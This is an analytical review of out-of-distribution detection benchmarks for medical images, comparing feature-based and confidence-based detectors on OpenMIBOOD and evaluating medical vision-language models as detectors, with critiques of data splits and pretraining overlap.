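MDS measures the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class in the last layer of features before the logits. MDSEns measures this distance, dₗ, at several layers and adds the results:

s(x) = Σₗ wₗ dₗ(x)

Logistic regression on labelled ID and OOD images sets the weights wₗ. Tuning switched off the optional ODIN-like pixel changes for MIDOG and OASIS-3 but kept them for PhaKIR.

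Residual uses only the directions in which the training features hardly vary. If the columns of R are those directions, the score is

s(x) = ‖Rᵀz‖

Victor Saase's linear entry in the 2020 MOOD challenge used much the same idea on voxels. Suppose three features have standard deviations of 3, 2 and 0.1 in the training images, and Residual keeps only the third. An image 6 units from the mean along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 2 but a Residual score of 0, because Residual ignores that feature. An image 0.5 units from the mean along the third feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 5 and a Residual score of 0.5, so both detectors give it a higher score than the first image.

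ViM adds information from the classifier. It turns the length of the residual into an additional "virtual" logit, f₀ = α‖r‖, and works out the softmax probability of this logit:

P(OOD | x) = exp(f₀) / (exp(f₀) + Σⱼ exp(fⱼ))

This ranks images in the same order as α‖r‖ + E(x), the sum of the scaled residual and the energy score. With f₀ = 6, an image with class logits of (5, 1) has an OOD probability of 0.73, while one with class logits of (10, 6) has an OOD probability of 0.02. Large class logits can therefore cancel out an unusual residual, which is a risk if the classifier is overconfident on OOD images.

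### Near-OOD results

Gutbrod and colleagues rank the detectors by their average AUROC on near-OOD images, which they consider the most dangerous in practice. They multiply AUROC by 100, so a score of 50 is chance level. The table shows nine of the 24 detectors.

| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
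| Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 |
| MDS | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| KNN | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| ODIN | 61.37 | 41.78 | 59.53 | 54.23 |
| MSP | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |
| DICE | 54.15 | 53.33 | 26.14 | 44.54 |

The averages hide large differences between the tasks. ViM leads the energy score by 49 points on brain scans and 41 on endoscopy, but by only 6 on histology, where no detector except MDSEns reached 66.

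Some of the 24 detectors also perform almost identically. On brain scans, MSP, temperature scaling and a generalised entropy score called GEN have identical AUROCs, as expected with only two classes. The energy score and the maximum logit differ by only 0.07 on average.

Most of the detectors have false-positive rates far too high to be usable. Gutbrod and colleagues define this metric inconsistently, but their rates for individual datasets are whole multiples of 1/251, 1/427 and 1/181, and these denominators match the sizes of the ID test sets. The rates must be the share of ID images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. ViM flags 84% of ID images on histology, 55% on endoscopy and 7% on brain MRI. A pathologist using ViM to catch nearly all the unfamiliar tumours would also get false alarms on most of the familiar ones.

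The brain MRI results look much better, but a change of scanner alone could produce them. ViM scored 98.19 on stroke patients and 97.63 on T1-weighted scans from the withheld scanner, which show people with the same two diagnoses as the ID set. KNN scored slightly higher on the withheld scanner (97.56) than on strokes (96.25). The stroke scans come from a separate collection with 33 cohorts. Gutbrod and colleagues removed four cohorts for poor image quality, but this can't make the remaining scans match those in OASIS-3.

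OASIS-3 also contains repeat scans of the same people. The paper describes a random split into training and test scans but doesn't state whether all of a person's scans were kept in the same set. If some people had scans in both, the ID test scans would resemble the training scans more than a new patient's would, which would make OOD scans easier to separate from them.

### Changes of rank between tasks and groups

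KNN came third on near-OOD brain scans and ninth on near-OOD endoscopy. The results for individual endoscopy datasets help to explain this and several other reversals:

| Detector | Medium smoke | Heavy smoke | Cholec80 (near) | EndoSeg15 (near) | EndoSeg18 (near) | Kvasir-SEG (far) | CATARACTS (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 45.67 | 84.43 | 96.65 | 94.81 | 99.87 | 99.98 | 97.02 |
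| ViM | 63.64 | 81.14 | 68.44 | 83.25 | 91.73 | 50.04 | 60.64 |
| Residual | 39.11 | 75.13 | 59.53 | 75.98 | 95.46 | 48.33 | 66.30 |
| KNN | 24.01 | 44.09 | 64.17 | 61.22 | 40.92 | 31.22 | 44.28 |
| ODIN | 31.16 | 37.39 | 63.17 | 43.58 | 18.59 | 83.53 | 60.10 |
| MSP | 23.77 | 40.30 | 61.67 | 54.20 | 34.61 | 28.45 | 36.56 |
| Energy | 23.74 | 40.25 | 60.77 | 45.38 | 14.38 | 27.36 | 41.32 |

On EndoSeg18, which shows robotic surgery on pigs, Residual scored 95.46 and KNN 40.92. In a map of the network's features, most EndoSeg18 images lie near the training images of one instrument, the grasper. KNN measures ordinary distance to the nearest training images, so it classifies the EndoSeg18 images as in-distribution. Residual probably succeeds because these images deviate in directions where the training features hardly vary, so even a small deviation is unusual.

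ODIN ranked second on far-OOD endoscopy, with an average of 71.82, but 19th of 24 on near-OOD endoscopy. Tuning set its temperature to 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, so its lead over MSP on the far-OOD images must come from its changes to the input pixels. The same changes made it worse than MSP on EndoSeg18, which shows pig surgery with robotic instruments. A developer who chose ODIN for its far-OOD score would get a detector that scores those images as more in-distribution than images of the operation it was meant for.

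ViM also did worse on far-OOD endoscopy (55.34) than on near-OOD endoscopy (81.14), although far-OOD images should be easier to detect. Residual and MDS show the same pattern. This is probably because the classifier was trained to look for instruments, which does little to teach it to distinguish parts of the body. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp images in Kvasir-SEG contain an instrument, so "no instrument" is the correct answer for nearly all of them, even though they come from a different part of the body than the training images.

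Gutbrod and colleagues explain the smoke results by saying that medium smoke often drifts through parts of the frame without an instrument, so the network's features barely reflect it. This would account for an AUROC near 50, but not for KNN's 24.01, which means that smoky frames usually had closer neighbours in the training set than clear frames did.

The video split may explain why. All the clear test frames come from Video 01, which supplied no training images. The smoky test frames come from Video 01 and the four videos that supplied the training images. A smoky frame could therefore closely match a clear training frame from the same patient, while the clear test frames show a new patient. If so, the smoke test partly measures whether the patient appears in the training data.

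The paper's text also contradicts its tables on this dataset. The text says that Residual performed well on medium smoke and that the energy term lowered ViM's score. But the supplementary table gives ViM 63.64 and Residual 39.11, and the averages in the main table are consistent with those scores, so the mistake is probably in the text.

Precision-recall results on endoscopy can be misleading because OOD frames greatly outnumber ID frames. On cataract surgery, DICE had an AUROC of 22.82, far worse than chance, yet its AUPR with OOD as the positive class was 99.28. OpenMIBOOD therefore calculates AUPR with each class as the positive one and reports the harmonic mean of the two values, which is low if either is low.

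### Scanner changes and the success of MDSEns

Gutbrod and colleagues marked the MDSEns result as potentially misleading. MIDOG divides its slides into ten domains by tumour type, scanner and laboratory. Domain 1a is the ID set, and the others show what MDSEns responds to:

| Domain | Difference from the ID slides | MDSEns | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Scanner only | 98.56 | 57.87 |
| 1c | Scanner only | 99.82 | 62.65 |
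| 5 | Tumour type only | 71.50 | 64.48 |
| 7 | Tumour type only | 73.78 | 54.89 |
| 6a | Tumour type, species, scanner and institution | 98.95 | 65.21 |

Domain 5 contains human neuroendocrine tumours from the same institution and scanner as the ID slides. Domain 6a contains soft tissue tumours from dogs, scanned elsewhere on different equipment. To catch 95% of the OOD images, MDSEns would falsely flag 84% of ID images for domain 5 and 2% for domain 6a. Domains 1b and 1c contain the same cancer as the training images, and a change of scanner alone is enough for almost perfect detection.

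The near-OOD average of 91.84 on MIDOG therefore depends on the mix of domains. Five of the seven near-OOD domains involve another scanner or staining procedure, and MDSEns averages 99.5 on those. It averages 72.6 on the two without an apparent change of equipment. If two domains had involved such a change and five had not, the overall average would have been about 80.

Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours, and compare it with the success of simple intensity statistics on 3D scans. The other three leading detectors use only the last feature layer. They respond little to a new scanner, but also little to a new tumour. MDSEns was still the best of the 24 detectors on domains 5 and 7, so its early layers may detect some real differences between tumours.

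It is also unclear whether a detector should flag domain 5. Neuroendocrine tumours contain dividing cells too, so the classifier's three labels still apply. The paper reports F1-scores only for ID images, so readers can't tell whether the classifier fails on other tumours or works well enough that an alarm would be unnecessary.

The second reason for caution is that the layer weights come from validation images in the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) refitted the weights using one OOD dataset at a time. Early layers received most of the weight for some shifts in MIDOG, middle layers for some in PhaKIR and later layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet classifier led to different weights. A hospital that fitted MDSEns on slides from another scanner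 could not assume that the weights would also suit an unfamiliar tumour.

The smoke results fit this account. The validation images for PhaKIR's near-OOD group included no smoke, and MDSEns scored only 45.67 on medium smoke, behind ViM.

### Confidence scores below chance

MSP and the energy score work only if the classifier is more confident on ID images than on OOD images. In several OpenMIBOOD tests, the opposite was true. When the PhaKIR classifier labelled an image "Grasper", the average probability it gave that label was 79.07% for ID images, which show gallbladder operations, and 94.04% for EndoSeg18 images, which show pig surgery. A detector that flags low-confidence images will therefore flag the gallbladder operations more readily than the pig surgery. On EndoSeg18, the confidence-based detectors had an average AUROC of only 33.71.

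Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to predict "Grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. They found similar overconfidence on the polyp images, where the classifier predicted "no instrument" with higher confidence than on ID frames. In the brain MRI benchmark, the classifier's outputs for "normal cognition" were almost the same on stroke patients as on ID scans, which left detectors little difference to use. MSP did far worse on T2-weighted scans, with an AUROC of 19.36, meaning that it usually gave them higher confidence scores than ID scans.

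Reversing the scores would not solve the problem, because it would help with some kinds of images and hurt with others, and nobody can know in advance which kind will arrive. It would raise the energy score's AUROC from 14.38 to 85.62 on EndoSeg18 but lower it from 60.77 to 39.23 on Cholec80.

*CURE-OOD* also found reversed energy scores, but they were caused by what logits mean in survival models. The PhaKIR case is closer to the argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that confidence-based detectors wrongly treat uncertainty about the label as evidence that an image is OOD. ImageNet photographs of several known objects are ID but have an uncertain label, and these detectors separated them from OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The images of robotic instruments are the opposite case, because they are OOD but the classifier labels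 them with little uncertainty.

### Medical and ImageNet rankings

Gutbrod and colleagues ran the same 24 detectors on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. The table adds SCALE, which rescales an image's features before computing the energy score.

| Detector | Medical, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.14 | 54.48 | 74.51 |
| ViM | 80.74 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
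| Residual | 79.82 | 48.37 | 66.99 |
| MDS | 78.61 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| KNN | 71.58 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| SCALE | 59.67 | 81.36 | 96.53 |
| MSP | 53.19 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 48.81 | 76.35 | 89.61 |

The five best detectors on near-OOD medical images all rank in the bottom six on near-OOD ImageNet. Across all 24 detectors, the rank correlation between near-OOD results on medical images and on ImageNet is about −0.47, so a developer who followed the ImageNet ranking would tend to choose a detector that is weaker on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues consider ViM the closest to an all-round choice, although many detectors beat it on near-OOD ImageNet.

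OpenMIBOOD offers a tentative explanation. The medical images vary less than photographs do. The average standard deviation of pixel brightness is 0.148 for MIDOG and 0.149 for PhaKIR, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. The medical classifiers also have far fewer classes. Both differences could make the ID features more compact, so that OOD images are easier to detect by their distance from those features, whereas ImageNet's thousand classes may give detectors more useful information in the logits.

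Pixel variation can't be the whole explanation. It is almost the same in MIDOG and PhaKIR, but feature-based detectors beat confidence-based ones by an average of 10 points on MIDOG and 21 on PhaKIR. The researchers did not vary the number of classes alone or the spread of brightness alone, and they leave the causes to future work.

Later results suggest that the contrast may depend on how the ImageNet network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues used different trained weights for the same ResNet-50 architecture and added two sets of small, simple images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. MDS averaged 89.83 and the energy score 41.68, so the feature-based detector scored higher on natural images as well.

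The added images alone can't have caused this reversal, so the change of network must have made a large difference. If the energy score had kept its AUROCs from OpenMIBOOD's ImageNet test and scored zero on both new sets, its average would still be at least 55. If MDS had kept its AUROCs from that test and scored 100 on both, its average would be about 76.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied this effect on a larger scale, testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed in training. Many detectors worked well on networks with ordinary training but deteriorated on those trained by other methods. Detectors that used richer internal features deteriorated less. A network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would support OOD detection.

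OpenMIBOOD uses only one trained network per task, so its ranking could also change if someone retrained the classifiers. Its results are good evidence that an ImageNet ranking can mislead a medical developer, but weaker evidence that the medical images themselves cause the rankings to differ.

### Later detectors on the same images

Other researchers have begun to use the benchmark. The pytorch-ood library includes a script that reproduces the MIDOG test by Gutbrod and colleagues. *ReMaD* (2026), a method for adapting pretrained models without tuning, uses the same MIDOG split to test on images unlike those most general models were trained on. It compares its detector only with Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, so the detector is hard to rank among the 24 in OpenMIBOOD.

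Krumpl and colleagues provide a fuller comparison. They ran 22 existing detectors on the original OpenMIBOOD networks alongside their own, PRISM, which tries to use several layers without needing OOD examples:

1. Take the features at several depths of the network and average each feature map to one number.
2. Rescale each layer's vector to length 1, so that no layer dominates, and join the vectors into one.
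3. Use PCA on the ID training images to find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors vary most.
4. Measure the Mahalanobis distance d within those directions and the length of the residual r outside them.
5. Multiply the two:

s(x) = d(x) · ‖r(x)‖²

MDSEns computes a distance at each layer and combines the distances using fitted weights. PRISM joins the layers before computing a single score, so it has no layer weights to fit.

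PRISM averaged 94.86 on the three medical tasks. MDSEns, which needs OOD examples, averaged 98.41, and Residual, the best of the other detectors that don't, averaged 85.40. These averages leave out the covariate-shifted images and add unrelated ones such as everyday photographs, so they are not comparable with those of Gutbrod and colleagues. PRISM's inventors ran the comparison themselves, though they used the same settings for PRISM on every task.

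On the medical tasks, the residual alone scored 95.72, slightly better than the full method, while the distance alone scored 91.42. On ImageNet, the distance did better, scoring 89.94 against 76.39 for the residual. Residual's high rank in OpenMIBOOD is consistent with the medical result, since it also uses only directions in which the training data vary little.

PRISM may share the main weakness of MDSEns, because it also uses early layers that respond to colour and texture. Krumpl and colleagues report its results by near-OOD and far-OOD group instead of by MIDOG domain, so it is unclear how well PRISM recognises a new tumour type when the scanner and stain stay the same.

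## Medical vision-language models as detectors

The detectors in OpenMIBOOD start from a classifier trained on labelled images of the known classes. A vision-language model can start from the names of those classes, so a hospital could in principle set up a detector without collecting any images. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Similarity to the class names was an unreliable score, with AUROCs from 13 to 88 (50 is chance). Later studies found that the same models' image features often detect OOD images better.

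### Scoring an image against class names

A vision-language model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce feature vectors of the same length. Developers train both encoders on captioned images so that an image's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a new image, the user writes at least one phrase, or prompt, for each known class, such as "a retinal photograph showing diabetic retinopathy". The model computes the cosine similarity sⱼ between the image's vector and that of each prompt j, and predicts the class with the most similar prompt. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

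The usual OOD score is maximum concept matching (MCM), from Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. It applies a softmax with temperature τ to the similarities and takes the largest result:

s(x) = −maxⱼ [exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)]

This is the MSP formula with similarities in place of logits. A classifier learns its logits from images of the known classes, and its features may leave out anything that doesn't help tell those classes apart. Because a vision-language model learns from captions on many subjects, its features may also represent conditions not on the user's list. The user can add a class by writing another prompt, but the wording of the prompts affects the score.

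Like MSP, MCM depends only on the differences between class scores, so an image that matches every prompt poorly can get the same score as one that matches them well.

### The models and test images

Ju and colleagues tested seven models. Meta CLIP has had little medical training. BioMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP and UniMed-CLIP cover many types of medical image, while FLAIR specialises in retinal photographs, QuiltNet in tissue slides and MedCLIP in chest X-rays. The test images were:

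| Known classes | Semantic shift (near-OOD) | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs: normal, diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration | Ultra-wide-field photographs of the known classes |
| Lung tissue: benign, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Colon tissue: benign, adenocarcinoma |
| Chest X-rays: normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans of the known classes |

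Each test had 300 ID images and between 204 and 300 OOD images. The far-OOD set consisted of 300 everyday photographs from ImageNet.

Some of these labels are debatable. Hong and colleagues would class a change from X-ray to CT, or from lung to colon, as contextual shift instead of covariate shift. COVID-19 pneumonia is also a kind of pneumonia, so a model that confidently matches it to the "pneumonia" prompt is arguably right.

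### Results by type of shift

Ju and colleagues proposed *hierarchical prompts*, which add details such as anatomy, diagnostic criteria and lesion shape to the class name. They also tested detectors tuned on a few labelled ID images. One of these, LoCoOp, learns the prompts' wording as a set of numbers from 50 images per class.

The table gives AUROCs by type of shift. For each type of image, it shows the model that best recognised the known classes.

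| Images (model) and shift | Highest similarity, no softmax | MCM | MCM, hierarchical prompts | LoCoOp | LoCoOp, hierarchical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (FLAIR), semantic | 40.3 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| Retina (FLAIR), covariate | 42.8 | 42.4 | 87.7 | 52.3 | 62.4 |
| Retina (FLAIR), far-OOD | 73.8 | 76.4 | 82.4 | 92.1 | 88.3 |
| Chest X-ray (UniMed-CLIP), semantic | 44.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
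| Chest X-ray (UniMed-CLIP), covariate | 62.5 | 75.9 | 82.5 | 71.2 | 82.9 |
| Chest X-ray (UniMed-CLIP), far-OOD | 47.2 | 62.9 | 35.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| Tissue (QuiltNet), semantic | 60.9 | 55.9 | 63.0 | 55.6 | 69.5 |
| Tissue (QuiltNet), covariate | 38.1 | 39.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 49.9 |
| Tissue (QuiltNet), far-OOD | 83.2 | 51.9 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 66.7 |

Plain MCM was close to chance on unseen diseases for all three models. Hierarchical prompts raised its AUROC by 7 to 17 points, and tuning raised it further. This is the most consistent benefit in the study, though even the best AUROC, 77.9, would leave many unseen diseases undetected.

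The results for covariate shift varied much more. Hierarchical prompts doubled MCM's AUROC on ultra-wide-field photographs but slightly lowered it on colon tissue. Tuning hurt detection on the retinal images, where LoCoOp with hierarchical prompts scored 62.4 and the same kind of prompts without tuning scored 87.7. Tuning may have made the model assign high confidence to diabetic retinopathy, which the ultra-wide-field photographs also show.

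UniMed-CLIP scored only 35.1 on everyday photographs with hierarchical prompts and 13.3 with prompts that had a single level of detail, although these should be the easiest images to reject. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assign nearly all everyday photographs to one class with high confidence.

Medical pretraining gave no general advantage in detection. Meta CLIP could not classify the medical images, but it detected the everyday photographs with an AUROC of 99. Ju and colleagues report that the specialised models performed poorly on semantic and covariate shifts, although they were better at recognising the known classes, where FLAIR, for example, reached an AUROC of 94.28. The comparison does not cleanly separate medical from general pretraining, because Ju and colleagues count the medically pretrained BioMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP and UniMed-CLIP as general-purpose models.

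### Diseases the models had already seen

Ju and colleagues count a disease as unseen by a vision-language model if it is missing from the prompts, even if the model learned about it in pretraining. This differs from the definition for an ordinary classifier, where a disease is unseen if it is missing from the training labels.

This happened with FLAIR. *A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)* (Silva-Rodríguez, Chakor and colleagues, 2023) describes the 38 datasets used to train and test the model. Pretraining excluded FIVES, the source of Ju's ID and semantic-shift images, and DeepDRiD, the source of the ultra-wide-field photographs. But the pretraining labels included both "unseen" diseases. One dataset contributed 101,442 photographs labelled as glaucoma or no glaucoma, more than a third of all the images.

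FLAIR's AUROC of 66.7 on these diseases therefore does not measure how it would respond to a condition it had never encountered. A hospital worried about glaucoma could add a "glaucoma" prompt. A better test could have used retinitis pigmentosa, macular hole, cataract and pathologic myopia, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues had removed from the pretraining data. The far-OOD test has a similar problem, since FLAIR's image encoder started from a network trained on ImageNet, the source of the everyday photographs.

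UniMed-CLIP may have been pretrained on some of the same images later used to test it. Khattak, Kunhimon and colleagues (2024), in *UniMed-CLIP*, list ChestX-ray8, an earlier release of the NIH chest X-ray collection, among the sources of their 5.3 million image-text pairs. They used a language model to turn its disease labels into captions. Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, later tested UniMed-CLIP on NIH X-rays with "unseen" findings. The benchmark they used has no duplicates between the ID and OOD sets, but they do not mention checking it against the pretraining data.

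Entrants in the CXR-LT 2026 challenge had to name six "OOD" findings without training on labels for them. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* describes an entry that used a model already tuned on radiology reports from MIMIC-CXR. These reports probably mention scoliosis and several of the other findings, so the model may have learned about them without the banned labels.

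Training a model on OOD material doesn't necessarily make that material harder to detect. Meta CLIP probably detected everyday photographs so well because it had learned to represent them. But results on familiar diseases may overestimate how well these models detect conditions that no training caption has described.

### Reviewers' objections

MICCAI published the reviews of the paper by Ju and colleagues. One of the three reviewers recommended rejection because the benchmark combined existing datasets and the method consisted of writing prompts. The three meta-reviewers accepted the paper, and one argued that rigorous validation matters more than novelty in a benchmark.

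Another reviewer doubted that hospitals could reproduce prompts written by GPT-4o. Ju and colleagues replied that they had used GPT-4o only once per category, that clinicians had checked the prompts, and that doctors could write similar ones themselves. This answers the practical objection, but prompts with different wording could still produce very different results. Changing only the prompts lowered UniMed-CLIP's far-OOD AUROC from 62.9 to 13.3.

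The same reviewer pointed out that the gains were inconsistent. Ju and colleagues attributed this to the models' pretraining and replied that their tuned method consistently improved detection of the harder cases, particularly covariate shift. But the improvement is not consistent in their own table, where adding hierarchical prompts to LoCoOp lowered the AUROC on colon tissue from 57.2 to 49.9. A third reviewer asked whether they had separated patients between training and test sets. They replied that they had followed the official partitions and avoided leakage, but did not say whether those partitions separate patients.

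One meta-reviewer also advised including established OOD detectors in future work, since the task does not require a vision-language model. Their absence is the most important gap in the study. Every detector in the main comparison uses prompts or tuned versions of vision-language models, so the results cannot show whether text helps more than a distance between image features would.

### Text similarity against image features

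*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) compares MCM with image-feature detectors on retinal images. MCM accepts an ultra-wide-field photograph of diabetic retinopathy because it matches the "diabetic retinopathy" prompt well, but the wider view and different lighting make its image features differ from those of ordinary retinal photographs. Given labelled in-distribution images for reference, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 70.8 on this shift and a Mahalanobis detector 68.6, compared with 42.4 for MCM. Hierarchical prompts scored higher than all three, at 87.7.

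PROTON itself collects its reference images during use:

1. If the model gives an incoming image's class a probability of at least 0.7, store the image's features under that class.
2. Average the stored features of each class to make a prototype.
3. Measure the new image's distance from the closest prototype, and combine it with MCM in a weighted sum.

This raised the AUROC for covariate shift to 66.3 without any labelled images. The first step is the weakness, because MCM often gives high confidence scores to covariate-shifted images too, and these can enter the store. When only 10% of the incoming images were ID, the AUROC fell to 50.9. If a hospital replaced its camera, PROTON might therefore soon accept the new images as normal.

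The size of PROTON's improvement is also uncertain. Das and colleagues report the same AUROCs for MCM and the other prompt-based baselines as Ju and colleagues, but the two papers list different numbers of covariate and far-OOD images. The baseline figures and PROTON's may therefore come from different test sets.

Two further studies used OpenMIBOOD's images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) found that Ju's hierarchical prompts did worse than plain MCM in all four near-OOD tests (two datasets, each with two models). The paper's own method, which averages MCM scores over several layers of the image encoder, reached an AUROC of 100 with UniMed-CLIP when separating brain CT from brain MRI, but only 54.6 on near-OOD tissue from MIDOG.

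MCM is badly suited to the MIDOG test because the prompts all describe one kind of image. Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.40 to each of nine prompts. With τ = 1, its largest softmax value is 1/9, or 0.111, the lowest possible. An unrelated image with a similarity of 0.20 to one prompt and 0.10 to the other eight gets 0.121, so MCM ranks it as more likely to be ID.

Islam and colleagues compared MCM with a detector that fits a Mahalanobis distance to the image features of unlabelled ID images. Their own detector, CLASP, combines image features with the similarity to every prompt at several layers, and measures the Mahalanobis distance of the combined values.

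| OOD images | Model | MCM | Mahalanobis | CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, near-OOD | UniMed-CLIP | 47.3 | 80.5 | 87.5 |
| MIDOG, near-OOD | BioMedCLIP | 40.1 | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Chest X-rays, other findings | UniMed-CLIP | 54.2 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
| Chest X-rays, other findings | BioMedCLIP | 57.1 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| Chest X-rays of children | UniMed-CLIP | 78.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Chest X-rays of children | BioMedCLIP | 54.5 | 95.7 | 97.3 |

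The Mahalanobis detector was far better than MCM on tissue images and children's X-rays, where the images differ in scanner, preparation or patient group. On other chest findings, Mahalanobis was slightly better with one model and no better with the other. Large-scale pretraining has not made unseen findings on X-rays easy to detect.

CLASP's results suggest that the similarities contain useful information and that MCM discards much of it. On MIDOG, keeping only the highest similarity at each layer lowered CLASP's AUROC from 87.5 to 79.8. However, CLASP used 1,815 ID images to learn the normal pattern of similarities, so it loses the main practical advantage of text, which is that a hospital can start without any images.

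CLASP also had near-perfect AUROCs on brain tumours, while the Mahalanobis detector scored 51.6 with UniMed-CLIP. This comparison is doubtful, because the competing detectors' false-positive rates are all multiples of 2.5%, and several of them, such as 62.5%, are impossible with the 181 ID scans that Islam and colleagues describe. The competitors may have been tested on a smaller set.

### A trained detector with two branches

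Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, combined text similarity and image features in a model trained for endoscopy. Kahya and colleagues had combined text with example images for whole slides, but without training. DBMF has two branches:

- The *text-image branch* learns to match images to prompts such as "a photo of normal" followed by the class name. Its score adds up the similarities to all the class names except the best match, then subtracts the best match. An image that clearly fits one class gets a low score.
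- The *vision branch* trains an ordinary classifier and measures the Mahalanobis distance in its features.

The final score is a weighted sum of the two, after standardisation. Yue and colleagues tested it on two public collections of 8,000 images each. In Kvasir-v2, three classes of normal anatomy were ID and five classes of disease or polyp removal were OOD. GastroVision had 11 ID and 16 OOD classes, and the OOD classes again covered disease and treatment. This task is closer to detecting disease than unsuitable images.

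The table gives AUROCs with two image encoders, ResNet18 and the vision transformer DeiT. The last column shows the best of 11 image-only detectors.

| Dataset and encoder | Text-image branch | Vision branch | Both | Best image-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2, ResNet18 | 88.1 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 91.8 (ODIN) |
| Kvasir-v2, DeiT | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.6 | 94.5 (Mahalanobis) |
| GastroVision, ResNet18 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 81.5 | 79.8 (NECO) |
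| GastroVision, DeiT | 82.1 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 82.0 (NERO) |

Using both branches improved on the better single branch by 0.6 to 3.3 points. The lead over the image-only detectors was negligible on Kvasir-v2 and 1.7 to 3.8 points on GastroVision. The abstract's improvement of "up to 24.84%" is a drop in the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, from 76.7% to 51.9% on GastroVision with DeiT. At that threshold, DBMF would still accept about half of the abnormal images. Yue and colleagues copied the competitors' results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those detectors, so small differences could come from how the images were split.

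It is unclear how much the words contribute. One part of the training pushes the vectors of the class names apart, toward the same cosine similarity for every pair, −1/(K − 1) for K classes (an angle of 120° for three classes). If training fully achieved this, the vectors would no longer show which classes have similar meanings, and the names would work much like arbitrary labels. Replacing the text encoder with fixed, evenly spaced vectors would show whether language adds anything.

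Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a vision-language model with artificial OOD examples designed to be hard to distinguish from known diseases. They reported that it detected unknown diseases better than existing methods did on three public datasets.
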